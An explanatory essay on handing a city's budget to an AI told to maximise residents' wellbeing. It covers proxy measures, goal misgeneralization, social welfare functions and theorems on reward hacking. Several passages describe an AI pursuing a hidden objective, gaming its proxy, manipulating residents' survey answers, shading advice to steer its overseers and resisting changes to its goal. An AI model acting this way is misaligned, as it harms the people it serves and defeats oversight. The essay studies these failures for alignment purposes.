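# Delegating a Benevolent Objective to an AI That Acts for a Whole Population, and Verifying That It Pursues It

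## What it would mean to delegate a benevolent objective

Delegating a benevolent objective to an AI system means giving it authority over public decisions and instructing it to use that authority for the good of the people those decisions affect. Can anyone write down the wellbeing of a whole population in a form that a machine can act on? If someone has done so, how would the population find out whether the system is pursuing that objective or a different one that has looked similar so far?

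In an imaginary city of 300,000 people, the council lets an AI system set the annual budget and local taxes, and instructs it to make residents' lives go as well as possible. The system decides how much money goes to buses, clinics and parks, who pays for them, and how much the city holds in reserve. Nobody on the council is corrupt or careless, and the company that supplied the system wants it to work. The task is modest, but it raises the same difficulties as the general case.

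### Where the instruction can go wrong

The objective the council writes down has to match what the residents want, the trained system has to pursue that objective, and the system's actions have to cause what it pursues. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

The first step is to write the objective. An *objective* is what people mean a system to bring about, written in a form that ranks or scores outcomes. "Make residents' lives go as well as possible" does not yet rank or score anything. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, discuss a similar instruction, "make us happy", which could refer to pleasure, general satisfaction with life, or a range of other things. So the council uses the average answer to a yearly survey in which residents rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. That average is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing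 that matters. It can rise without anyone's life improving. If the system raises the charges that fall hardest on tenants in the poorest district, and many of them move away, the average goes up because they had been the least satisfied people in the city.

This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone makes it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart saw this pattern in the monetary targets of the 1970s and described it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. There are now theorems about when it happens, but the law began as a joke. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation. He had noticed that the old relationships broke down worst for the measures of money that central banks had picked as targets.

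Suppose the council does better and writes an objective without this flaw. The system still has to learn it. Engineers generally do not type a goal into a modern AI system; they adjust the system over many training examples until its behaviour scores well. This produces a *decision rule*, a mapping from situations to actions. (Machine learning researchers call this a "policy", but that word is better kept here for government policy.) More than one decision rule can score well on the same examples. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of a model that both perform well in training but behave differently on new data. Which version the engineers get depends on the model's built-in leanings and partly on chance.

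Suppose the city's system was trained on data from two decades of steady growth, when well-run cities had both contented residents and growing reserves. The system learned the objective "build up reserves", which scored perfectly on all of that data. When a recession arrives, the system keeps saving while residents lose their homes.

Shah and colleagues produced failures of this kind in small simulated worlds. They rewarded an agent for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it, steering competently around obstacles but collecting repeated penalties, although the reward was correct and the penalties were among its observations. The reward is also correct in an example from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where an agent rewarded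 if and only if it collects a coin in a game learns to head for the end of the level instead.

Another of the simulated worlds is closer to a city's situation. The agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer of them were left. As it got better at chopping, it usually stripped the area bare, and it learned to harvest sustainably only after a long barren period. Its success had created a scarcity that its earlier experience had not prepared it for. In the same paper, an agent trained on short episodes full of monsters kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone, while an agent trained on longer, more varied episodes did not. But the researchers knew which situation was missing from the training, and a city can't be as sure what its next crisis will look like.

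The reserve-building goal is a *hidden objective*, a goal that a system pursues but that its stated objective and ordinary behavior don't reveal. A system can have a hidden objective without deceiving anyone. Over twenty good years, a system that pursued reserves would have passed much the same budgets as one that pursued welfare.

Finally, the system may pursue the right objective but be wrong about how to achieve it. A *world model* predicts how society will change after each possible action. The city's world model relies on a pattern in past data, that towns with low business taxes had busy high streets. So the system cuts the tax. Neighbouring towns, which had no reason to compete before, cut theirs as well. No shops come, and the city closes a clinic to cover the lost revenue. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains why public policy is prone to this error. The patterns in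 past data may be real, but they depend on the institutions and policies of their time, and people behave differently when policy changes. In Steele's example, restricting the sale of wedding rings would have little effect on the birth rate, however well ring sales used to predict it. As a remedy, the economist Robert Lucas proposed building people's likely reactions into the forecast. Steele adds that the forecast may still be wrong for other reasons.

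It matters whether a bad budget comes from a wrong goal or a wrong prediction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better predictions help a system that is merely incompetent, but can make things worse when the goal is wrong, because the system then plans more competently towards it. Better forecasts would have prevented the city's tax blunder, but they would have helped the reserve-builder hoard more efficiently.

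Calling an objective "well-specified" means only that the text matches what people want. The trained system may still pursue something else, and its actions may have different effects. Korinek and Balwit divide the process a little differently, into identifying a goal, conveying it and carrying it out, and they warn that in practice these steps do not separate cleanly. In one of their examples, a developer wants a hiring tool without racial bias and so leaves race out of the data, but the tool picks it up from names, addresses and schools. They class this as a failure of implementation, though one could as easily blame the way the developer put the wish into practice before training began.

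*Verification* means gathering evidence or proof that a system pursues the intended objective, including in situations it has not yet met. Those situations are the hardest to cover, since twenty years of good budgets in prosperous times may not show how the system would budget in a recession.

### A principal with 300,000 members

In economics, a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*. The principal gains because the agent knows more, can do more or has more time. Korinek and Balwit stress that the agent needs freedom to use these advantages, and that the same freedom makes a misaligned agent harmful. A council that worked through every line of the system's budget itself would be delegating very little.

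Besides having goals that conflict with the agent's, the principal may lack information. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows from economics a list of ways this can happen. The principal may be unable to observe whether the agent acts faithfully, or to judge the agent's abilities and character before hiring it. The principal may also know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court or regulator. All of these problems apply to the council. LaCroix also counts a system as misaligned if its objective is perfect but nobody can effectively monitor it. That stretches the word, since such a system might be doing exactly what it should. It seems clearer to say that the city cannot know whether the system is doing what it should.

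LaCroix also holds that an AI agent, unlike a human one, has no values of its own, because people program its objective. This is true of the objective that engineers write, but the agent that followed the wrong bot is a reason to doubt that it is also true of what training produces.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, writes the gap between agent and principal as a subtraction:

D = U − W

U is the value that the agent's objective assigns to an outcome, and W is the principal's welfare in that outcome. The size of D is meaningful only if U and W are on a common scale. In Perrier's model, each AI delegate acts for a single principal, who has a single W. The city has no such W until somebody decides how to combine the welfare of 300,000 residents into one score, and residents may disagree about the method.

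It is not obvious who the principal is. An AI agent usually serves its developer, deployer, operator and end user at once (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026), and deciding whose interests come first is partly a governance choice. Korinek and Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it considers everyone it affects. For example, a budget system could do exactly what the council wants but still fail the residents.

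If the residents are the principal, the AI has to act for people who disagree. Korinek and Balwit handle this with a partial ordering, in which people may all prefer A to B and A to C but share no view on B against C. Nearly every resident would put safe drinking water ahead of a new fountain, but they will not agree on whether a library is worth a higher tax bill. Larger groups tend to agree on less. Korinek and Balwit define a system as socially aligned if it respects the rankings that people share. That is a sensible standard, but a budget has to set an amount for every item, and the shared rankings leave much of it undecided.

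The system cannot ask everyone about every budget line either, so it will have to infer what residents would want for most of its decisions. Residents also cannot drop the system as easily as a client can drop a financial adviser, because they would have to win over a majority or move away. Korinek and Balwit consider the best case, in which a perfect altruist sets an AI system's goals for everyone's benefit. They argue that the altruist becomes a dictator after misjudging what society prefers, or once those preferences change, and they see this as a serious risk where no democratic process can correct the goals.

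### Adviser, revocable agent, ruler

How much these difficulties matter depends on what the city has handed over. The system could be an *adviser*, which drafts a budget for the council to vote on. It could be an *agent with a revocable mandate*, which sets the budget, though the council can still overrule it or end the arrangement. Or it could be a *ruler*, which sets the budget and which nobody can remove.

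The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known classification is similar to this one but not identical. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) distinguishes an oracle, which answers questions, from a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next, and from a *sovereign*, which has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-range objectives. A sovereign acts without waiting for orders, but it may still be possible to dismiss it. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, remarks that an AI with an ordinary office job would qualify. The city's revocable agent may therefore be a sovereign too, while a ruler is a sovereign that can no longer be dismissed.

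Using the system only as an adviser does not remove the problem. Bostrom worries about an oracle that shades its answers to steer people towards its own agenda. The reading-group guide raises a more mundane possibility that may be harder to deal with. A preview of a complicated plan has to be a summary, and if the system is wrong about what people value without knowing it, the summary may leave out the detail that would have alarmed them. A council that approves a 900-page draft after an evening's discussion has in practice delegated the decision to the system.

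A revocable mandate depends on both the machine and the institutions around it. The machine must have *corrigibility*, which means that authorised people can correct, modify or shut it down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes this as hard to guarantee, since a capable agent pursuing almost any goal may have reason to keep that goal from being changed. It also distinguishes corrigibility from submissiveness. A budget system that yields to anyone with the password, and not just to the council, is submissive rather than corrigible. For institutions, *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) distinguishes answerability from accountability. Logs and audits can make an algorithm answerable, but accountability requires a person or institution that bears responsibility and that others can sanction, remove or overrule.

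Legislatures already delegate to agencies that know more than the legislatures do and that may drift from their original purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law for rules about when such delegation may occur, what it may include and which procedures keep an agency under control. The analogy is useful for an AI whose authority can be revoked, but much less so once the AI is a ruler, because those rules presuppose a legislature and courts with power over the agency.

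In late 2026 the choice between these arrangements became a public argument. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, denied that people should surrender their free will to AI. Days later, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026) said that key decisions across global society could soon pass to machines. Castro separates the question of machines governing people from that of machines doing more of people's work. A city budget is hard to place in either category because it looks like accounting but also decides who gets a clinic.

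### What would count as a yes

An attempt to write a benevolent objective would succeed if a highly capable system could pursue the objective as hard as it can, in a city that keeps changing, and residents would recognise the results as their lives going well. The objective would not have to rank everything, and it could return a choice to the council where residents share no ranking. An objective that gives good results only when pursued weakly would fall short of this standard, though it might be good enough for an AI that only advises.

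Verifying that a system pursues a benevolent objective requires evidence that would have been different if the system were pursuing something else. Healthy reserves in good years don't provide this evidence, because a system that aimed to hoard would also have produced them. The evidence must also bear on situations the system has not faced, such as recessions and epidemics.

How strong it must be depends on the mandate, and Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, make this precise. They ask when a rational principal should let an agent decide *any* problem that might come up. If the two share the same values, the principal must have "total trust" in the agent, a condition that they take from earlier work:

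E<sub>principal</sub>[X | E<sub>agent</sub>(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

If the principal learns that the agent expects at least 150,000 residents to be in work next year, the principal must expect at least 150,000 too, and the same must hold for every other quantity that could matter. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter: the agent must prefer one action to another whenever the principal would after learning the agent's beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues call this near-perfect alignment and think it rarely holds in practice.

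Delegating a limited kind of decision requires much less. The agent only has to do better on average over the problems likely to arise, and greater knowledge can make up for a fair amount of misalignment. But a capable system will face different problems than people would have, because it has options they lack, such as sophisticated manipulation. The model also assumes ideally rational parties and a single principal. The results are meant as a lower bound on the difficulty, and a divided population can only add to that difficulty.

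The city might need far less evidence to let a system set the bus budget for one year, with a council that can take the job back, than it would need to make a system its ruler. The council can keep collecting evidence while the system works and dismiss it if necessary. Because a ruler could not be dismissed, only evidence collected before it takes office could make a difference.

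## How welfare economics writes a population's wellbeing as one objective

The city still needs a rule that combines all its residents' wellbeing into one score. Economists call such a rule a *social welfare function*. It takes each resident's level of wellbeing under a plan and returns a number, and the best plan is the one with the highest number. Economists have studied these functions for decades, and they know fairly precisely what assumptions are needed to write one down.

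### From rankings to numbers

Welfare economics usually starts from what each person prefers. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, rely on a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu. He showed that if a person can compare any two outcomes, never ranks outcomes in a circle, and does not reverse a ranking because of a vanishingly small change, then a *utility function* exists that gives a higher number to whichever outcome the person likes more.

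Infinitely many sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. If a resident prefers a clinic to buses and buses to a tax cut, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe this correctly, but so do 100, 2 and 1. Only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so adding one resident's numbers to another's would be arbitrary.

The city could combine residents' rankings by majority vote, without adding up numbers, but this doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose one resident ranks the clinic first, then buses, then the tax cut. Another ranks buses first, then the tax cut, then the clinic. The last ranks the tax cut first, then the clinic, then buses. Two of the three prefer the clinic to buses, two prefer buses to the tax cut, and two prefer the tax cut to the clinic. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785.

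Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other procedure would do better. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), he wanted a procedure to meet five conditions:

- It works whatever the residents happen to prefer.
- It always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the ranking puts that option higher.
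- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become society's.
- The order of two options depends only on how residents rank those two, and not on what they think of some other option.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five once there are more than two options.

Each condition looks mild, so it is natural to try dropping one. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, violates the last condition. In the encyclopedia's example, three voters rank four candidates, and B beats A by 11 points to 10. One voter then moves B from second place to last, and A wins by 10 to 9, although no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B. Residents who knew the budget system worked this way would have a reason to misreport what they want.

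Another option is to stop requiring the procedure to work for all possible preferences. If the only question is how much to spend on parks, most people have a favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when voters have preferences of this kind and their number is odd, majority voting gives a consistent ranking, and the median voter's favourite wins. This avoids Arrow's result when there is one amount to choose, but it doesn't generally extend to a budget with hundreds of amounts.

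### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Amartya Sen suspected that rankings contain too little information, but he proved in 1970 that adding how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help by itself. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains that the strength of a resident's preference for the clinic over buses has meaning only when compared with the strength of another of that resident's preferences, such as the one between buses and the tax cut. That comparison brings in a third option, which Arrow's last condition forbids.

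Assuming *interpersonal comparability* does help. This means assuming that one person's level or gain of wellbeing can be compared with another's. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense, but Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider them the most promising way out of his theorem. It is hard to see how a council could choose between a homeless shelter and a golf course without making them.

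The available rules depend on which comparisons we can make between people. Suppose we can compare gains and losses but not levels of wellbeing. We can then say that the clinic helps one resident twice as much as it hurts another, but not which of them is better off. Roberts reports that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, the only rules left are sums in which each person may carry a different weight. Treating everyone alike makes the weights equal, which gives the utilitarian rule. If we can instead compare levels but not gains, a rule that treats everyone alike and gives worse-off people at least as much weight as better-off ones must rank plans by the level of the worst-off person. This rule is called *maximin* and is associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

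Roberts shows that a planner who can compare only levels and gains of wellbeing between people cannot hold the common moral view that each further increase in inequality matters more than the last. Suppose a planner thinks that levels of 10 and 10 for two people are exactly as good as 8 and 14. If the scale has no natural zero or unit, doubling every number and then subtracting 10 changes nothing of substance. The planner must therefore also think that 10 and 10 are as good as 6 and 18, where the gap between the two people has doubled and so has the extra total wellbeing that offsets it.

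To hold that view, the planner needs a scale with a meaningful zero, so that it makes sense to say one person is twice as well off as another. Nebel (2024) calls this the strongest kind of scale on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare. It is doubtful that a 0-to-10 survey question supplies such a scale.

### How much the worst-off should count

With a scale of this kind, the city can choose from a whole family of rules called *power means*. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use them in a proof that an aligned AI government could exist under certain assumptions. For N residents with levels u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>N</sub>, all above zero, the score is

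W<sub>q</sub> = [(u<sub>1</sub><sup>q</sup> + … + u<sub>N</sub><sup>q</sup>) / N]<sup>1/q</sup>

The lower q is, the more weight the score gives to worse-off residents. At q = 1, the score is the ordinary average. At q = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the score is defined as the geometric mean, the Nth root of all the levels multiplied together. As q falls without limit, the score approaches the level of the worst-off resident.

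Suppose plan A would leave three residents at wellbeing levels of 2, 8 and 8, and plan B would leave them all at 5. The last column gives the value of a tiny gain to someone at 2, compared with the same gain to someone at 8.

| Rule | q | Plan A | Plan B | Winner | Weight at 2 relative to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 6 | 5 | A | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 5.04 | 5 | A | 4 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 4 | 5 | B | 16 |
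| Minimum | −∞ | 2 | 5 | B | unlimited |

The winning plan changes at a q of about −0.04. Choosing q is a moral judgment. Better data could show that plan A would leave the worst-off resident at 3, or that most people in the city dislike inequality, but two people could agree on every such fact and still disagree about whether one resident should lose three points so that two others gain three each.

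The choice of zero can also change which plan wins. If the residents had answered on a scale from 1 to 10 and an analyst relabelled it 0 to 9, everyone's score would drop by a point. Plan A's geometric mean would fall to 3.66 against 4 for plan B, so B would win. Adding five points to everyone's original scores reverses the ranking by harmonic mean, which then narrowly favours A. The average and the minimum give the same winner wherever zero is. So a programmer who picks a rule between those two makes a moral decision about inequality and also decides, possibly without noticing, what counts as a life at zero.

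### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi thought reason could show that a population's wellbeing should be measured as the sum of its members' wellbeing. He began with choices between gambles, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown could be used to assign numbers that represent more than the order of a person's preferences. If a resident doesn't mind whether she gets a library for certain or a coin toss between a clinic and nothing, the library's value to her is halfway between the value of the clinic and the value of nothing.

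Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out Harsanyi's aggregation theorem for a fixed population. The theorem assumes that each person's ranking of gambles obeys the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and that the overall ranking, of what is better for society, obeys them too. It also assumes that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is strictly better for someone. It follows that a sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with suitable units for each, represents the overall ranking. Mongin (1994) quotes Harsanyi as holding that this result requires nothing more than Pareto-optimality and Bayesian rationality.

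Harsanyi also argued from the choice of an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society. Plan A gives this observer a one-in-three chance of 2 and a two-in-three chance of 8, an average of 6, while plan B guarantees 5. If the numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a rational observer chooses plan A. Rawls later imagined a similar chooser who considers only the worst case and so chooses plan B.

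Sen objected that these utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and that nobody had shown that they measure how well off people are. Suppose the numbers 2, 5 and 8 in the two plans are levels of wellbeing, and the residents are cautious, so that each one's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is −1 divided by wellbeing. The sum of utilities is −0.75 for plan A and −0.6 for plan B, so B ranks higher. All of Harsanyi's assumptions hold and the rule adds up utilities, but it ranks plans by the harmonic mean of wellbeing.

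Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" in which people would act as utilitarians while refusing to call utility by its name. Sen appealed to introspection to explain where separate welfare numbers come from. Greaves thinks they were arguing about the meaning of a word. On this account, utilitarians before the 1940s had never fixed which numerical scale "well-being" referred to, and Harsanyi was entitled to fix it. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but does not accept that this feature answers the objection. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) add assumptions to the theorem so that its conclusion can be interpreted as utilitarian.

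Even if Greaves is right, the city gains little. Defining wellbeing as von Neumann–Morgenstern utility makes adding it up look natural, but the council would then have to decide whether residents' caution about risks to themselves should determine how much one of them may lose for the benefit of others. The two seem different, since a person may be happy to gamble with her own savings and still object to a plan that makes a neighbour poor.

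Greaves accepts another problem with the theorem. Each person's utilities come from that person's own choices, so nothing determines how one person's unit compares with another's. The theorem therefore supports a *weighted* sum of wellbeing but does not determine the weights. If the resident who would be at 2 under plan A gets more than twice the weight of each of the others, plan B has the higher weighted sum.

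The unanimity assumption also has critics. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued that people's factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference as their tastes. Everyone in the city might support a new stadium because each half expects to be the half that profits. Both halves can't be right, so a budget system with good forecasts would have to decide whether to respect their agreement even though it rests on a mistake.

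### What else someone has to decide

So far the numbers 2, 5 and 8 have stood for wellbeing, which this section has not yet defined. There are three main theories. Hedonists identify it with pleasure and the absence of pain, desire theorists with getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists with things such as health, knowledge and friendship, which they consider good for a person whether or not she wants them.

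The choice of what to count as wellbeing affects how well one can compare people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, comparisons are hardest to justify for pleasure, because only the person concerned can feel it. Satisfaction of desires seems easier to compare, since one could give everyone the top score for getting what they want most. This would give someone content with cheap food the same score as someone who is satisfied only by caviar and gets it, and it may be unfair to treat them as equals. Lists of resources or capabilities avoid this difficulty, but somebody has to decide what goes on them.

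A list means the aggregation problem also arises within each person. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) counts health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships among the parts of flourishing, and warns against AI systems that treat wellbeing as a single objective to maximise. Hedden and Nebel (2024) suggest treating each dimension as if it were an individual with its own preferences. Combining health and friendship into one person's score is then much like combining two residents' wellbeing into one city's score, except that the dimensions may not be measured on the same kind of scale.

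Somebody also has to decide whose wellbeing counts. The city could include only registered residents, or it could add commuters, children, people in the next town who breathe its exhaust fumes, and animals. Any of these choices can change which of two plans ranks higher.

When plans affect how many people there are, the sum and the average can rank them differently. Suppose plan B also makes room for four newcomers who would each live at level 1. Its sum rises from 15 to 19, above plan A's 18, while its average falls from 5 to about 2.7. Ranking populations by their sum implies that for any population with excellent lives, there is a better one that is much larger and whose members have lives barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. For example, a city of 2.5 million people at level 1 ranks above a city of 300,000 people at level 8, because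 its sum is 2.5 million and the smaller city's is 2.4 million.

Using the average avoids this, but it counts the birth of a happy child as a loss if the child is slightly less happy than average. Roberts mentions a norm that a newcomer's wellbeing must exceed for adding them to be an improvement. With a norm of 2, the four newcomers would count against plan B. Someone has to choose the norm, though, and a low one brings back much of the repugnant conclusion.

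The objective also needs a weight for future wellbeing. Berdoz and Wattenhofer multiply wellbeing by a discount factor for each period of delay, because people prefer immediate rewards. With a discount of 3% a year, a point of wellbeing in a hundred years counts for about a twentieth of a point today. With 1%, it counts for more than a third. If plan A's loss came at once and its gains came 23 years later, a 3% discount would be just enough to give plan B the higher sum. At 1%, the gains would have to come 69 years later. Impatience is a reason to discount within one person's life, but a poor reason to care less about people born later. A small discount for the chance that humanity will not survive is easier to defend.

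When the stakes are very large, the best choice can depend on whether wellbeing has an upper limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates how much risk of human extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the enormous growth that advanced AI might bring. The planner would pay heavily to reduce the risk and might prefer not to build the technology at all. But if utility can grow without limit, the planner may accept the risk, because a good enough future then outweighs the chance of having none. It is uncomfortable that such a decision could depend on the shape of the utility curve far beyond anything people have experienced.

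Finally, governments change what people want. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the members of society and their utilities stay constant, since otherwise the system's future objective would not be well defined. But schools, advertising and housing shape people's wishes, and a capable system could do so on purpose. Suppose it adopts plan A and then persuades the resident at 2 to expect less from life, so that she now reports a 5. Plan A now beats plan B on the average, the geometric mean and the harmonic mean, and ties with it on the minimum, although she still has no clinic. A hedonist might accept this as a real improvement if she does feel better, while someone who judges wellbeing by an objective list would see none. Using her old preferences would prevent this, but it would commit the city to preferences she may have had good reasons to abandon. Some researchers would rather base the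 objective on people's power to pursue whatever they come to want, which avoids choosing between old and new preferences but requires a measure of power.

### Ways to settle the open choices

The residents could choose the parameters themselves, but their vote on the principle can then become a vote on the plan. Because q is a single number, each person may well have a favourite value and like others less the further they are from it, in which case Black's result gives a consistent answer. But if the three residents know where they would end up, the two who would be at 8 under plan A have every reason to vote for a q that selects it, and A wins by two to one.

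Residents could instead grade each plan, and the plan with the highest median grade would win. This avoids Arrow's theorem if residents understand the grades in the same way. If the grades are their wellbeing levels, plan A's median is 8 and plan B's is 5. A would still win if its worst-off resident were at 0 rather than 2.

Deliberation might help, especially if people discuss the principle before they know which plans are on offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and colleagues found evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to the orderly pattern that Black's result requires. But the city has to settle q, the discount rate and the treatment of newcomers together, and majority voting on several numbers at once can produce cycles again. People not yet born can't take part, and a vote on who counts requires first deciding who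 votes. A vote can give the choice valuable legitimacy, but it doesn't show that the choice is right.

Another reply is to accept that nobody knows which rule is right. The council assigns each rule a probability of being correct and has the system maximise the expected score. With equal probabilities for the four rules in the table, plan A scores 4.26 and plan B scores 5, so the system chooses B. If each rule instead counts as one vote for the plan it scores higher, the plans tie.

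The result of the averaging also depends on how one writes the rules. If the council is divided only between the average and the minimum, Plan A wins when the average has a probability above 75%. Replacing the average with the sum lowers that threshold, even though the two rank plans identically as long as the population stays the same. Plan A leads by 18 to 15 on the sum and trails by 2 to 5 on the minimum, so it now wins when the sum has a probability above 50%, although nobody's moral views have changed. Comparing how much is at stake under two moral theories, like comparing how much is at stake for two people, requires a common scale, and neither theory provides one.

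The most cautious reply is to let the system act only where the rival rules agree. This extends the partial ordering that Korinek and Balwit propose for people who disagree, applying it to moral rules instead. Every rule in the table ranks 6, 6 and 6 above plan B. But the rules disagree about plans A and B, so the system could not choose between them, and whichever plan is already in force would continue. If that is plan A, the resident at 2 would stay there for as long as the rules disagree.

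The cautious approach becomes more useful if deliberation first narrows the range of rules. A plan D that leaves the residents at 4, 7 and 7 ranks below plan B under the minimum, but above it under every power mean from the average down to a q of about −4. A council that had ruled out the most extreme concern for the worst-off, without agreeing on an exact q, could let the system choose D over B. The council would still have to decide between A and B itself, and many of the hard choices in a budget are like that one, benefiting some residents at the expense of others.

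## What mathematics shows about maximising an imperfect measure

Even if the council settled its moral disagreements and knew exactly what welfare is, it would still have to give the system a measure of welfare, and that measure would probably leave something out.

Say the city has 10 units of money to divide between health (h) and companionship (c), which covers things like lunch clubs and visits to people who live alone. True welfare is

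W = √h + √c

The square roots mean that each extra unit does less good than the one before. An even split gives the highest welfare, 4.47. But nobody has a good measure of companionship, so the council scores the system on √h alone, and the system moves all the money to health. Its score rises from 2.24 to 3.16, while welfare falls from 4.47 to 3.16.

Most of the loss of welfare comes late. Moving the first unit away from companionship lowers welfare by 0.02 points, while moving the last one lowers it by 0.84. If the city had started with 1 unit for health and 9 for companionship, moving the first four units would have raised both welfare and the score. A council watching then would have concluded that it had chosen a good measure.

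### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and all of them can occur in a city.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. The council pilots fifty programmes and expands the five with the best results. Some of the five were partly lucky, so as a group they do worse after the expansion than the pilots suggested. Every inexact measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest to overcome, since one can estimate how much of a high score is luck and subtract that part.

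*Extremal* failure happens when the system pushes the measure outside the range in which anyone has tested it. If the system shortens clinic appointments from 15 minutes to 12, clinics treat more patients and residents become healthier. If it then shortens them to 3 minutes, doctors start missing diagnoses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where strong optimisation leads to outputs that were rare in the scoring model's training data, and superficial signs of quality then dominate the score.

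In *causal* failure, the system changes something that goes along with the goal but doesn't produce it. Suppose parents who love reading buy more books and also raise children who read better. A system that posts a hundred books to every family then increases the number of books at home without improving the children's reading.

*Adversarial* failure occurs when someone with other aims manipulates the measure. If the city pays clinics per visit, they may split one visit into two. The budget system could also manipulate the measure itself, by talking unhappy residents into giving better survey answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how language models over-optimise a learned score. It warns that its models were too weak for such manipulation and that its findings may not extend to models capable of it.

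### When the objective leaves something out

In the health example the loss is limited, because spending on companionship can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when the loss has no limit. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but resources are scarce. A robot maximises a score that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could raise its score by giving up a little more of that attribute.

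The main theorem adds a condition that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, if the attributes contribute separately to welfare and each adds less and less relative to the resources it takes. Whichever attributes the score includes, the robot then eventually pushes welfare below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is more worrying for things like pollution or distrust, which can get worse for a very long time, than for the lunch clubs.

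Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a stricter test in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of decision rule could raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A score that counts only the attic is hackable because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

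Unhackable proxies become much rarer once the robot, or a budget system, may randomise. Suppose three budgets have true values of 10, 6 and 0, and the proxy ranks them correctly but values them at 10, 4 and 0. A coin toss between the best and worst budgets has an expected value of 5 on both scales, which is above the middle budget's proxy value of 4 but below its true value of 6. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomised decision rules, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every rule as the true objective does, or if one of the two ranks all rules as equal. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. The result still holds when the comparison is limited to rules that score close to the maximum.

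For a finite list of decision rules, however, some imperfect proxy that is neither trivial nor hackable always exists. This favours giving the system a short list of rules to choose from, though the council would still have to find the right proxy. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. Their definition counts a proxy as hackable even if its only fault is giving too low a score to some excellent plan that no one was likely to find.

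In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that a system that partly shares people's aims and partly pursues its score does worse than the ideal whenever the score omits something people value. It also tends to put too little effort into whatever the score omits. If the city's system gives its score and true welfare equal weight, their model predicts 8 units for health and 2 for companionship. Welfare is then 4.24, only about 5% below the best possible, so an inevitable distortion can be small. Welfare can even rise despite the distortion, as it would in a city that began with 1 unit for health and 9 for companionship, where welfare was 4. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) allows for such cases by applying the term "reward hacking" only when a system does worse than some ordinary decision rule would have done.

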